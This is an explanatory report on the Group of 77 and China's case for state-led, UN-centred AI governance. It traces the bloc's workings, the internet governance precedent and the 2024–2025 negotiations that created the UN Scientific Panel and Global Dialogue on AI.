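# The Group of 77 and China and the case for state-led, UN-centred AI governance

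## Who are the Group of 77 and China, and what is the choice between intergovernmental and multistakeholder governance?

The Group of 77 and China (the Group) is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. It argues that governments should make decisions about artificial intelligence at the UN, with companies, scientists and civil society as advisers. Others would give those advisers a share in the decisions, or would start with a smaller set of willing states. Governments had the same argument over the internet from 2003 onwards, and much of the vocabulary dates from then.

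### A bloc of 134 countries

Seventy-seven developing countries founded the Group on 15 June 1964 in Geneva, at the close of the first UN Conference on Trade and Development. They wanted to bargain together over world economic rules they thought unfair. The Group has kept its name but now has 134 members, according to the G77's *About the Group of 77*. These countries are home to 80 per cent of the world's people, according to *Southern Solidarity* (Draguljić and Anspach, 2025). They range from rich states such as Singapore and Saudi Arabia to poor ones such as Chad.

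China backs the G77 politically and has contributed money to it since 1994, but does not regard itself as a member, so joint statements are issued in the name of "the Group of 77 and China". In a 2022 text for its website, the G77 counted 133 member states "plus China", while insisting that it has only one type of membership. Joint statements express China's position too, but what China says on its own does not commit the other 133 states.

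The chair rotates every year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uganda held it in 2024, Iraq in 2025 and Uruguay in 2026. The chair coordinates and speaks for the Group, but has no authority to decide on its behalf.

The Group's 134 countries reach a common position mostly by meeting in New York until nobody objects. In the Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024), Max-Otto Baumann and Anna Novoselova of the German Institute of Development and Sustainability drew on interviews with UN delegates and found hardly any other rules. A country that wants a say must send somebody, because the Group has no system for written contributions from its members. Many missions have only a handful of diplomats, and the regular coordination meetings alone can take up half of one delegate's week, so a core of about 10 to 30 states does most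 of the work. The Group once had a committee of 27 that prepared decisions for the full membership. That committee no longer exists, Novoselova and Baumann (2026) note, and there are no regional or thematic subgroups in its place.

One member then negotiates for everybody, and the chair's delegation reads out the group's statements. Kenya negotiated for the group for eight months in the AI talks of 2025. When the General Assembly adopted the outcome on 26 August, Iraq delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) and thanked the Kenyans in it. The negotiator has little room to compromise, since a concession usually means another round of internal talks. Sometimes the internal talks are not finished in time. On 3 March 2026, in a negotiation about reviewing UN mandates, Uruguay could offer only preliminary comments in the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group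 of 77 and China* (2026) because members were still consulting one another.

It seems sensible, then, to read a joint statement as a text that no active member would block, rather than as the considered view of 134 governments. It also matters who the active members are. Baumann and Novoselova single out a few states, including Cuba and Pakistan, for their uncompromising line towards the North, and describe China as going from "silent observer" to something of a "big brother" within a decade. Smaller members notice this but stay because the others support some of their proposals in return.

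### What a majority can and cannot do

By acting together, the Group's members gain voting power in the General Assembly, where each UN member has one vote. Palestine is on the Group's list but is only an observer at the UN, so the Group has about 133 of the 193 votes. If every state voted, an ordinary resolution would need 97 votes, and a resolution on an important question, which requires a two-thirds majority, would need 129. A united Group could pass either without outside support.

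And it usually is united. On average only about a tenth of members voted against the Group's majority in any given year of the past decade, according to the Global Observatory article, and Draguljić and Anspach found that solidarity in Assembly votes has held even as members' incomes have drifted apart. (Roll calls are an imperfect measure, since the many resolutions that pass by consensus leave no record of who was unhappy.)

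Tax is the clearest recent example of what developing countries can do with their majority in the UN General Assembly. Northern governments had long wanted to keep international tax rules at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. In 2023 the African states brought the matter to the Assembly and won by 125 votes to 48. The resolution set up a committee of governments to begin work on a binding framework for tax cooperation. Many Northern states saw this as a "loss of control", and in a sense they were right, because they are outnumbered in the Assembly but not at the OECD.

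Winning the vote did not oblige any state to change its tax laws, though. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can discuss and recommend. Its decisions bind members on the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and elections to UN bodies, but not on how they regulate companies at home. A treaty that grows out of an Assembly resolution binds only the states that join it. Northern governments can therefore discourage a majority vote by warning that they will ignore the result. A majority can still create a body, write its mandate and decide who sits on it. These powers are much more useful for settling which institutions should exist than for making a reluctant state or a large company obey.

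### Three ways to organise the decision

Diplomats use "intergovernmental" and "multistakeholder" without defining them. To clarify the terms, the table compares the two models on four practical questions. It shows each model in its pure form, but real bodies often mix them.

| Model | Who sets the agenda? | Who speaks? | Who decides? | Who may join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental | Governments | Governments, and others whom they agree to hear | Governments only | At the UN, every member state |
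| Multistakeholder | Governments, companies, civil society and technical bodies together | All of them | In some versions all of them as equals; in others governments keep the last word | Usually anybody with a stake in the subject |
| Club-based | The founding members | Members and their guests | Members | Whoever the founders admit |

Suppose somebody wants a panel of twenty experts to report on a new technology. In an intergovernmental process, the General Assembly would set the panel's size and the selection criteria, governments would propose or screen candidates, and all 193 states would have an equal say in the final list. A company scientist could well end up on the panel, but the company would have no vote on its membership. This process gives a country with no technology industry as much say as one with a large industry, but governments may trade seats for favours or block a good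 scientist whose views they dislike.

A multistakeholder process would begin with an open call and look for balance between kinds of organisation as well as between regions. In 2025, for example, the UN wanted a board to carry outside views into its review of twenty years of internet policy. The call went to non-governmental members of two existing internet bodies. DotAsia, which runs the .asia domain, published the names, each with a constituency: an Ecuadorian for civil society in Latin America and the Caribbean, an Egyptian for the private sector in Africa, an Australian for the technical community in the Western group. No member represented a government. The difficulty with such a board is knowing whom the African private sector, for example, has authorised to speak for it.

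A club of states could set up the panel most quickly. The seven governments of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, could agree on its members and perhaps invite one or two guests. Any other state would get a seat only if the G7 offered it one.

The G7 is intergovernmental in the strict sense, since only governments decide there, but the Group also cares about which states are included. In multistakeholder bodies that treat all participants as equals, its concern is whether a company's consent should count for as much as a government's. The Group prefers a UN body in which states decide, which addresses both concerns and gives the Group a majority.

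### "Respective roles": the quarrel over the internet

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two parts, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The Geneva meeting produced a declaration of principles and a plan of action, but governments could not agree on who should govern the internet. Non-governmental organisations already ran the internet's technical core day to day, above all ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California that manages the domain name system. Some governments wanted an intergovernmental body with authority over internet policy. Others thought such a body would ruin a system that worked.

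The Tunis Agenda, which came out of the second meeting, avoided this disagreement with a definition everybody could sign. It defines internet governance as the making and applying of shared principles, rules and procedures "by Governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". A government that wants to be in charge can read "respective roles" as a division of labour in which states make policy, companies run networks and civil society comments. Supporters of the multistakeholder model can read the same sentence to mean that all three govern.

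A second phrase, "enhanced cooperation", has caused even more disagreement. Several governments took it as a promise of a separate process for states to settle public policy on the internet, and some hoped for an intergovernmental internet council, which was never created. Two working groups under a UN commission took up the question but produced only controversial reports, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary by a supporter of the multistakeholder side. The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting open to everyone but with no power to make decisions, did flourish, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums have grown up around it.

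The argument resumed in 2025, when the UN reviewed the WSIS agreements, and the Group maintained its claim. In the G77's *General Comments by the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025), delivered on 15 October, it called enhanced cooperation "unfinished business" and said that authority over public policy on the internet "rests with States". In its written submission, which the civil-society project CADE summarised in *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, it asked for a formal structure for enhanced cooperation and for WSIS to keep its intergovernmental character. It also asked the UN to make the Internet Governance Forum permanent, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Group opposes open forums.

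Some governments, from the global South and elsewhere, went further and wanted a separate governmental track inside the Forum that could negotiate recommendations. The Forum's defenders saw this as a way to introduce an intergovernmental body without openly proposing one.

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) by consensus on 17 December 2025. In it, member states repeated the Tunis definition word for word. They agreed that internet governance must stay "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", again with each party in its respective role, and they made the Forum permanent. On enhanced cooperation, they reaffirmed the existing commitment and recalled the working group, but created nothing new. Some had wanted a governmental track, but member states instead asked the Forum to work towards "a dialogue among Governments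 with the participation of all stakeholders". That clause leaves unclear who is supposed to talk to whom. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reasonably describes it as a compromise.

The Group got less than it wanted on the wording. It complained afterwards that the package gave governments no stronger role and contained no clear funding for closing the digital divide. The CircleID commentator is pleased with the wording, and counts 51 uses of "stakeholder" and related terms, against 22 in the Tunis Agenda. A word count seems to me weak evidence of who holds power, and the way the document was produced suggests that governments do. They consulted widely for months, but they alone took part in the final negotiations in December on a text that affirms the value of multistakeholder cooperation. Even the board they had set up to represent outside views could not attend as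 a silent observer. When a handful of states objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs, the president of the Assembly put together the last compromise overnight.

### From the internet to AI

The Group has used WSIS as a precedent in its AI diplomacy from early on. At a summit in Havana in September 2023, its leaders proposed the Geneva principles and the Tunis Agenda as guides for the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation that states were about to negotiate. They wanted governments to lead and others to take an active part. Digital Watch's *Havana declaration* notes that the summit's declaration does not mention AI.

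That changed within months. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) of 29 February, the Group asked for the Tunis Agenda in the Compact's preamble and for a leading UN role in AI governance. It also asked how far, and in what capacity, stakeholders would take part in the negotiations. When talks opened on a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, the Group brought up the Geneva principles again in its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 17 January, though with the qualifier "as appropriate". It said the dialogue should combine inclusive participation with "a strong intergovernmental foundation".

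In its earlier *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024) of 12 February, the G77 accepted a multistakeholder approach to internet governance outright, with the participation of all states, the backing of the UN system, and each party acting "within their respective roles and responsibilities" as WSIS had set them out. It also acknowledged that stakeholders' contributions to the Compact were relevant, but insisted that the process stay "Member State driven throughout". The Group would therefore let companies and civil society take part, provided they do not make the decisions.

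The AI passage of that same statement asked for the full and equal participation of all *countries* and did not mention a multistakeholder approach, so the Group may not have simply applied its internet formula to AI. Firmer evidence of its position comes from 25 September 2025, when the UN launched the AI dialogue. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) for that occasion welcomed a platform "bringing together governments, academia, the private sector and civil society".

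## What does the Group want, and why is it wary of companies and small groups of states?

The Group set out its AI demands in February 2024, during the talks on the Global Digital Compact, and has changed them little since. It wanted an equal say for all countries, a leading role for the UN, and access to the technology on favourable terms for developing countries. It also wanted capacity-building for them, meaning help with the skills, institutions, computing power and money that a country needs to use and govern AI. On 12 February the Group complained that a paper summarising earlier discussions had not mentioned technology transfer, although the Group kept raising it. It listed "ending technological monopoly" among its priorities and suggested an international framework that would give developing countries preferential access to advanced technology. On 29 February it asked for checks on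 whether the promised money, training and technology arrived.

The Group gave its fullest account two years later. On 8 May 2026, at a New York meeting to prepare the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN's new forum on the subject), Uruguay said for the G77 that member states "must remain at the core of decision-making". Companies, academics and civil society could collaborate as long as the process stayed intergovernmental. This takes up only a few lines of the speech. Most of it is about what developing countries lack, including broadband, electricity, computing power and AI systems that work in their languages, and what they want done about it.

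The Group asserts most of this without arguing for it, so its reasoning has to be partly inferred. It seems to rest on four beliefs: that states have an equal right to decide, that a few companies and countries hold too much power over AI, that development is at stake for most of the world, and that each government needs room to choose its own policies.

### Why states should decide

In Geneva in July 2026 the G77 called the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum" for cooperation on AI. The UN's inclusiveness is hard to dispute, but its legitimacy is more debatable, because one vote per state gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same weight as India, with 1.4 billion, and many governments with a vote never won a free election. A better defence of its legitimacy is that no rival procedure has wider consent. Every UN member has accepted the Charter, whereas nobody has agreed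 on how to weigh a company or a charity against a government. This is a good reason to give every state a say, but it does not justify excluding everyone else.

The Group's case against company influence starts from the concentration of control over AI. In the May speech it said that a small number of countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control the data, infrastructure, computing power and technical capability. In July it added that the UN's new scientific panel had found the same concentration. The claim that control lies mainly in the North is less certain. Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, also object to the concentration but blame "a handful of US and Chinese transnational corporations". CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports their claim that these companies control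 over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The Group has an obvious reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because it negotiates jointly with China.

Concentration alone does not show that companies should have no share in decisions, since one could argue that the people who build the technology should help write its rules. An essay in the online magazine Bot Populi (2024) supplies the missing step by arguing that bringing all the interested parties together does not produce a result in the public interest, because the richest participants shape the outcome. It cites a count of more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy since the turn of the millennium, and says that powerful countries and large technology companies dominated them.

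It also gives an example of what market power can do without a formal vote. Meta released a translation model for 200 languages, 54 of them African. Small organisations such as Ghana NLP and Lesan did better than Meta in several of those languages, including Amharic and Tigrinya, but investment in local companies still dried up. This is only one case, and the essay does not give the amount the companies lost. The essay also calls for clear rules about who counts as a stakeholder on which issue and acknowledges that the right mix of governments and others will vary, so it is not simply a defence of the Group's position.

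For the Group, AI is "first and foremost, a development issue". *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, supports this view with an estimate that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but that only $1.7 trillion would reach the 152 countries and 6.8 billion people of the global South. These figures are hard to reconcile. The $15.7 trillion appears to come from a 2017 forecast by the accountancy firm PwC, which expected China alone to gain about $7 trillion. The $1.7 trillion must therefore exclude China, even though the global South has 6.8 billion people only if China is included. The estimate may still be a fair guide to how little the poorer countries can expect, but it is a poor guide to the prospects of the Group and China taken together.

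The Group repeatedly asks for more infrastructure, but building it would solve only part of the problem. Bot Populi quotes 2023 research by the mobile industry's association, GSMA, which found that only 5 per cent of the world's people lived outside the range of mobile broadband. Another 38 per cent lived within range but did not use it, in large part because of the price of data. AI could easily follow the same pattern, with many people able to connect to it but not using it.

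Even if development is the main stake, the connection with the UN has more to do with who sets the agenda, since a company or a small group of states could in principle supply the money and computing power. In their May declaration on digital technology, ministers of the G7 (2026) made commitments on AI safety, AI adoption, digital resilience and efficiency, and children's safety online. Technology transfer is more likely to become a top priority in a forum where the countries that want it have a majority. The Group's treatment of risk also reflects different priorities from the G7's. In its May speech, the Group mentioned "systemic risks" but spent most of its discussion of harm on bias, surveillance, manipulation and exclusion.

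The Group's last concern is "policy space", UN jargon for a government's freedom to choose its own laws and economic policies. The Group has long worried that trade rules could limit this freedom, and in an earlier *Ministerial Declaration* its foreign ministers asked that trade and investment agreements not stop governments from regulating in the public interest. The concern also applies to AI because, according to Bot Populi, large technology companies have lobbied for trade rules that would keep governments in the South from examining the source code of algorithms.

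Policy space sits awkwardly beside another of the Group's claims. In May it said that voluntary approaches alone are "insufficient" against systemic risks. That suggests binding rules, and a binding rule takes away some of a government's freedom. The speech does not ask for a treaty or specify whom the "adequate safeguards" would bind. Perhaps the Group would like rules that bind foreign developers and leave its own members free, but then it would need the cooperation of the states where those developers are based. (It does not object to everything voluntary. In July it asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" for capacity-building.)

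### The G7, the summits and the G20

Rich countries began most of the best-known AI initiatives outside the UN. G7 leaders started the Hiroshima Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by October had agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Other countries could later join a "Friends Group" to support the principles and code, which the G7 had written.

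The AI summits were more open, though the hosts still chose whom to invite. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks. South Korea and Britain held the next in Seoul in May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed its main declaration, and 16 companies made separate safety commitments. France and India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, endorsed its statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Only governments signed the declarations at the three summits, though company executives also attended.

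*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, counted the countries excluded from seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 of the UN's 193 members, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

The count of 118 countries outside all seven initiatives is probably the best single piece of evidence for the Group's complaint, but it has limits. The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, all of them open to UN members at large, so the 118 countries were not entirely absent from AI diplomacy. The count also does not distinguish countries that wanted to join and could not from those that never asked. Since the Group has about 133 UN members, at least 15 of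 them must have belonged to one or more of the seven initiatives.

The Group's speeches of February 2024, 8 May 2026 and July 2026 mention neither the Hiroshima Process nor any of the summits. The closest they come to attacking these clubs is a sentence in the May speech that rejects any approach that bypasses multilateral bodies or shuts out most of humanity. The charge of shutting out most of humanity fits the G7, whose members have about a tenth of the world's people. It does not fit Bletchley, where the 28 signatories included China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria and together govern well over half of humanity. Bletchley did leave out most of the world's states, but that is a different complaint, and the Group tends to treat the two complaints as one.

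The Group probably says little against the AI summits because its own members have taken part in them. Eleven members signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did China. India helped chair the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026, where 86 countries signed a declaration that relied on voluntary measures, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). Any active member can block a Group speech, so a speech is unlikely to condemn a summit that a large member hosted.

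China is blunter when it speaks alone than when it speaks with the Group. In September 2025 its deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, presented five principles at the UN: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and "real actions". In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) said that AI governance cannot become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" and that the UN should be its main channel. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and against using AI as "an instrument of hegemony". He named no country, but American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China are an obvious target. In May the Group said more mildly that measures restricting the flow of technology "must be carefully examined".

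BRICS, a bloc founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China that has since grown, took a similar position the day after Ma spoke. SAnews' *BRICS calls for inclusive global AI governance* (2025) reports that its foreign ministers asked for globally representative AI governance under the UN. In the same statement, they noted that BRICS admits new members according to its own criteria, so it is also a club with selective membership.

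The Group does not object to every small group of states. In their *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) of 25 September, the Group of 77's foreign ministers said that the UN should lead discussions on reforming global governance, and that the G20 "may" complement it. They were discussing global governance in general, not AI specifically. Like the G7, the G20, a forum of large economies, chooses its own members, but several of the Group's members belong to it. The ministers also welcomed the decision of Brazil and South Africa, two recent G20 chairs, to hold G20 foreign ministers' meetings at UN headquarters and open them to every UN member.

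The South Centre, a think tank that developing countries run jointly, makes the same distinction for AI. In September 2025 it praised the AI task force that South Africa had set up in the G20 (South Centre, 2025). Ten months later, it said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that "a handful of large economies alone" cannot decide how to govern AI. These positions are consistent if a small group of states may prepare ideas but should bring them to the UN for a decision. The Group appears to hold roughly this view, although it has not spelled it out for AI.

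### Objections to a state-led system

Some of the people who built the internet are among the critics. In July 2024, 39 engineers and other technical experts, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, wrote to the UN secretary-general about the draft Compact. They feared that some proposals could lead to "more centralized governance", and that governments were writing the document with little help from those who run the networks. *Who will control the internet?* (Lynch, 2024) traces the letter in part to amendments in which the Group and China had sought a "leading role" for governments. It also quotes David Kaye, a law professor and former UN expert on free expression, who did not mind the UN collecting scientific findings on AI but thought a UN headquarters process would bring politics into technical decisions.

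The Global Digital Justice Forum answered that the experts were defending a system that no longer existed, because a few companies now dominated the once-open internet. Bot Populi (2024) collected comments from some of its members. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch, a civil-society network, pointed out that the United States bans chocolate eggs with a toy inside as a danger to children, while technology companies release AI services around the world with hardly any regulation. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, argued that large companies had captured the multistakeholder forums. But Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa criticised the Compact for paying too little attention to basic inequalities before putting resources into AI.

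In August, Cerf and Carol Roach, who each chaired a body of the Internet Governance Forum, endorsed a revised draft of the Compact. Bot Populi calls this backtracking, but Cerf may have liked the revised draft better than the earlier one.

The experts' argument also seems stronger for the internet than for AI. Separate networks have to work together, and voluntary technical standards have let them do so for decades without a government in charge. But a company can train and release a powerful AI model without agreeing on anything with anyone else. The record of the internet's engineers is therefore weak evidence about whether AI developers would restrain themselves.

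*Network architecture for global AI policy*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, raises a related objection that does concern AI directly. It argues that it is too early to consolidate international governance, and that many separate efforts suit a complex, fast-changing technology. The case for experimenting is reasonable, but the arrangement in which 118 countries had no part was also made up of many separate efforts. The disagreement is narrower than it looks if the Group would let other forums complement the UN.

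The US government has objected for longer, and its objection matters more because so many of the leading developers are American. Lynch reports that in 2024, under President Biden, it circulated a confidential paper calling any proposals for new UN panels, funds or mechanisms on AI "premature". It still supported some UN work on AI that year. It led the negotiations on the General Assembly's first AI resolution, and in July it backed a Chinese resolution on capacity-building after China made concessions, including a change to a passage that gave the UN a central role in AI governance. The Trump administration went further in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

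The Group can reply that it has not asked for a world regulator. In its July speech, it said it wanted the UN to connect evidence, policy and practical help, which is far less than controlling a company's models. This answers the charge of overreach, but the Group would also be conceding that the system could require little of anyone.

Human rights are a harder subject for the Group. Its members include Cuba, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, and critics of the 2024 draft feared that state-led governance would shelter governments that spy on their citizens. Lynch reports that a coalition of digital rights organisations objected because the draft did not include a call for states to refrain from mass surveillance. In May 2026 the Group said it was concerned about "the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation", but it did not say whose misuse, and in the same speech it asked for full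 respect for national sovereignty. In February 2024 it had wanted the Compact to reaffirm each state's right to set national rules for internet use, in line with international law.

The critics have the stronger argument on state surveillance. When only states decide, the victims of that surveillance have no vote, and a bloc that works by consensus is unlikely to speak up for them. An advisory role for civil society does not fully answer this objection. Small groups of states have the same problem, however, since China and Saudi Arabia also signed the Bletchley Declaration, and repressive governments can buy surveillance software without the UN's permission.

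The remaining criticism is that governments lack the knowledge and leverage of the leading AI companies. The UN's own scientific panel supports the point about knowledge. It warned that AI is advancing far faster than governments' capacity to regulate it, according to Hossain (2026), in *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*. The Group has experienced this difficulty itself, and in February 2024 it asked for more time between rounds of negotiation, partly because small delegations had to consult experts at home. It proposes that the panel provide evidence, states provide political direction and UN agencies help to carry out the result. This could address the lack of knowledge reasonably well, provided the companies tell the scientists what they need to know.

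A speech in Geneva gives the Group little leverage, because it does not oblige a developer in California or Hangzhou to share a model or delay its release. The Group's members do have their own markets and data. The South Centre warns that developing countries may come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data, and the Group now describes data as a "strategic asset". A government could make access to its market or data conditional on how a company behaves. It would do so through national law, however, and many governments would have to act together for a large developer to notice. Neither the speech of 8 May nor the one in July proposes such conditions.

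## How far did the Group shape the institutions agreed in 2024 and 2025?

The United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, and the Group wrote neither. The American text, of 21 March, dealt with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems, and the Chinese one, of 1 July, with capacity-building. The Assembly adopted both without a vote. Neither created an institution, but both influenced the agenda that states later wrote for the Dialogue, which lists safe, secure and trustworthy systems first and gaps in capacity second.

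### What the Compact promised

The Panel and the Dialogue come from the Global Digital Compact. Sweden and Zambia ran its negotiation in 2024, and their first draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, already included a scientific panel that would report every six months. It also proposed a yearly dialogue that would include experts from companies and civil society and officials from government AI safety institutes, and a fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. The Group cannot claim to have invented either body. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel traces it to the Compact and to the secretary-general's advisory body on AI.

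The Group's wishes are easier to see in the May 2024 revision, which Digital Watch also reproduces. It called for "the full and equal participation of all countries" in governing new technologies, wording that was missing from the first draft and almost the same as the Group's in February. Sweden and Zambia had also replaced the open dialogue with an "International Contact Group" of government experts, which companies and civil society would support only from outside. On 16 May the G77 noted an effort in the new draft to include several of its key points, but did not say which. The wording on the UN's own role changed from "central" to "vital", which moved it further from the Group's wishes.

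In the Compact adopted on 22 September 2024, states dropped the contact group and promised a dialogue among governments "and all relevant stakeholders". They also dropped the $100 million fund, asking the secretary-general only for a report on voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building. They left nearly every practical question about the two new bodies to a second negotiation, including who would choose the scientists, whether governments would sit on the Panel, and whether the Dialogue would produce anything beyond discussion.

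### The climate panel as a model

That negotiation began in January 2025. The president of the Assembly had appointed two co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, to run it and draft the text. In its opening statement on 17 January, the Group spoke mostly about the digital divide and said little about how either body should work. On 19 February it presented a full design for the Panel, "akin to" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

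The IPCC is a body of governments that commissions work from scientists. Its 195 member states meet in a plenary, which sets the budget, decides what each report will cover and elects a bureau of 34 scientists. The bureau picks the authors from candidates nominated by governments and observer organisations, and the authors write the long report. Governments then go through its summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present, until everybody accepts the wording. This makes the findings hard for a government to disown later. The process is also slow, since a full round of reports takes five to seven years, and every government can dispute any sentence in the summary.

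The Group wanted a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states with fair shares for each region, and independent scientists in working groups under them. It did not ask for the right to approve summaries, either in February or in its next statement in March. The annual reports and quarterly digests it requested would also have been too frequent for 193 governments to approve line by line. So the Group seems to have wanted the IPCC's structure more than its approval procedure. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from the University of Oxford, also recommended a place for governments, in an advisory council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts.

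The Group proposed two tracks for the Dialogue, one for governments to discuss regulation, voluntary commitments and standards, and another for industry, academia and civil society to discuss technical and ethical matters. Nine days later, the co-facilitators took up part of this idea in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which listed options for the coming draft. They suggested "connected" intergovernmental and multistakeholder tracks, and a selection committee to oversee the choice of scientists.

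On 14 March the G77 turned down both suggestions. It said it "strongly rejects" a selection committee because states would elect the bureau and the scientists could be chosen by published criteria. It also did not want connected tracks, since governments and others had different roles, and said any occasional links between the two could be discussed later. The Group wanted the Dialogue to lead to policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks or new forms of cooperation, and to stay in one place because changing cities every year would make it harder for developing countries to take part. It asked for fellowships or training programmes at the Panel and for openness about who funded the two bodies, and saw no need for a high-level review of either.

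### Six months of drafts

The co-facilitators issued their first full draft five days later. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the secretary-general would appoint 20 experts to control the Panel's work, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to it. States would therefore elect only the weaker committee. The draft also replaced the Dialogue's two tracks with a single platform for governments and everyone else. The Group may have overestimated its bargaining power, since two connected tracks were on offer until it refused them.

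The draft known as Rev1 followed on 15 May, after five rounds of talks. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a new "Plenary on AI", a body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, comment on the Panel's work and decide where the next Dialogue took place. Rev1 came closer than any other draft to the Group's government plenary, but it also brought back the selection committee in a new form. An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, half elected by states and half named by the secretary-general, would choose the Panel. In years when the Dialogue met in New York, there would be consultations on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt.

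Rev2 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, dropped both the Plenary and the committee. Under it, the secretary-general would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. The draft reduced the declaration to a chapter on AI in the Compact's later review. The only reference to capacity-building in the Dialogue's agenda was the phrase "capacity gaps".

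On 17 June 2025, Global Partners Digital, a British organisation that works on human rights and technology, called Rev2 a "clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes*. It had liked Rev1's appointment committee and what it considered a fully multistakeholder Dialogue. It objected that Rev2 made the appointment of scientists more state-centred and confined outside participants in the Dialogue to one plenary segment. Its complaint about the Dialogue is fair as far as the wording goes, because Rev1 had promised multistakeholder thematic discussions and Rev2 used "multistakeholder" only for the plenary. Its warning against a "purely state-led" selection is less convincing, because under Rev2 the secretary-general would write the list of scientists, whereas under Rev1 states would have elected half the people who wrote it.

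The Group also objected to Rev2, but its main grievance seems to have been too little help for developing countries, whereas civil society feared too much state control. Global Partners Digital reports that the Group could not support the draft and wanted arrangements that gave priority to helping developing countries with their AI policies and laws. The closing statement that Iraq read out for the G77 on 26 August fits this account. In it, the Group said that it had shown "considerable flexibility", but that nobody should mistake this for a willingness to give up its core priorities. It put capacity-building "first and foremost", followed by a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and continuity for both bodies "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

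The co-facilitators addressed much of that grievance in the third revision of the text on 24 June. It expanded "capacity gaps" into a passage on access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills in developing countries, and added a paragraph calling on UN agencies to provide tailored assistance. The Panel would report to the Assembly up to twice a year instead of once. States would negotiate a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before the Compact's review, the strongest outcome in any of the drafts. But the Dialogue would now alternate between Geneva and New York.

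The resolution on AI governance proved contentious, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). On 17 July the United Nations' fourth revision replaced it with a negotiated declaration and dropped the request that the secretary-general give due consideration to states' nominees. The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), had told delegations in June that they hoped to finish quickly. They now put the text under a silence procedure, meaning it would stand unless somebody objected by one o'clock the next afternoon.

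Somebody apparently objected. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a copy of the UN's list of documents for the negotiation, shows a fifth revision dated 1 August. The Assembly adopted the final version by consensus on 26 August. This version restored the clause on states' nominations, as the Group would have wished, but made the declaration vaguer.

### What the Group got

The table compares the Group's requests of February and March 2025 with the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted as Resolution 79/325.

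| Subject | What the Group asked for | What Resolution 79/325 provides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | States elect the bureau; no selection committee | The secretary-general recommends 40 people after an open call, with "due consideration" to states' nominations; the Assembly appoints them | Partly won |
| State role in the Panel | A plenary of governments above the scientists | No government tier; members serve in a personal capacity and elect their own co-chairs, who hear states' views up to twice a year | Lost |
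| Format of the Dialogue | Two unconnected tracks | One multistakeholder plenary with a high-level governmental segment, plus thematic discussions | Lost |
| Outcome of the Dialogue | Policy recommendations and shared frameworks | A co-chairs' summary each year; after the second Dialogue's co-chairs consult governments, "common understandings" on priorities | Partly won |
| Location | The same place every year | Geneva and New York in turn | Lost |
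| Travel support | Measures to help developing countries take part; fellowships at the Panel | Encouragement to donors to pay for travel; no fellowships | Partly won |
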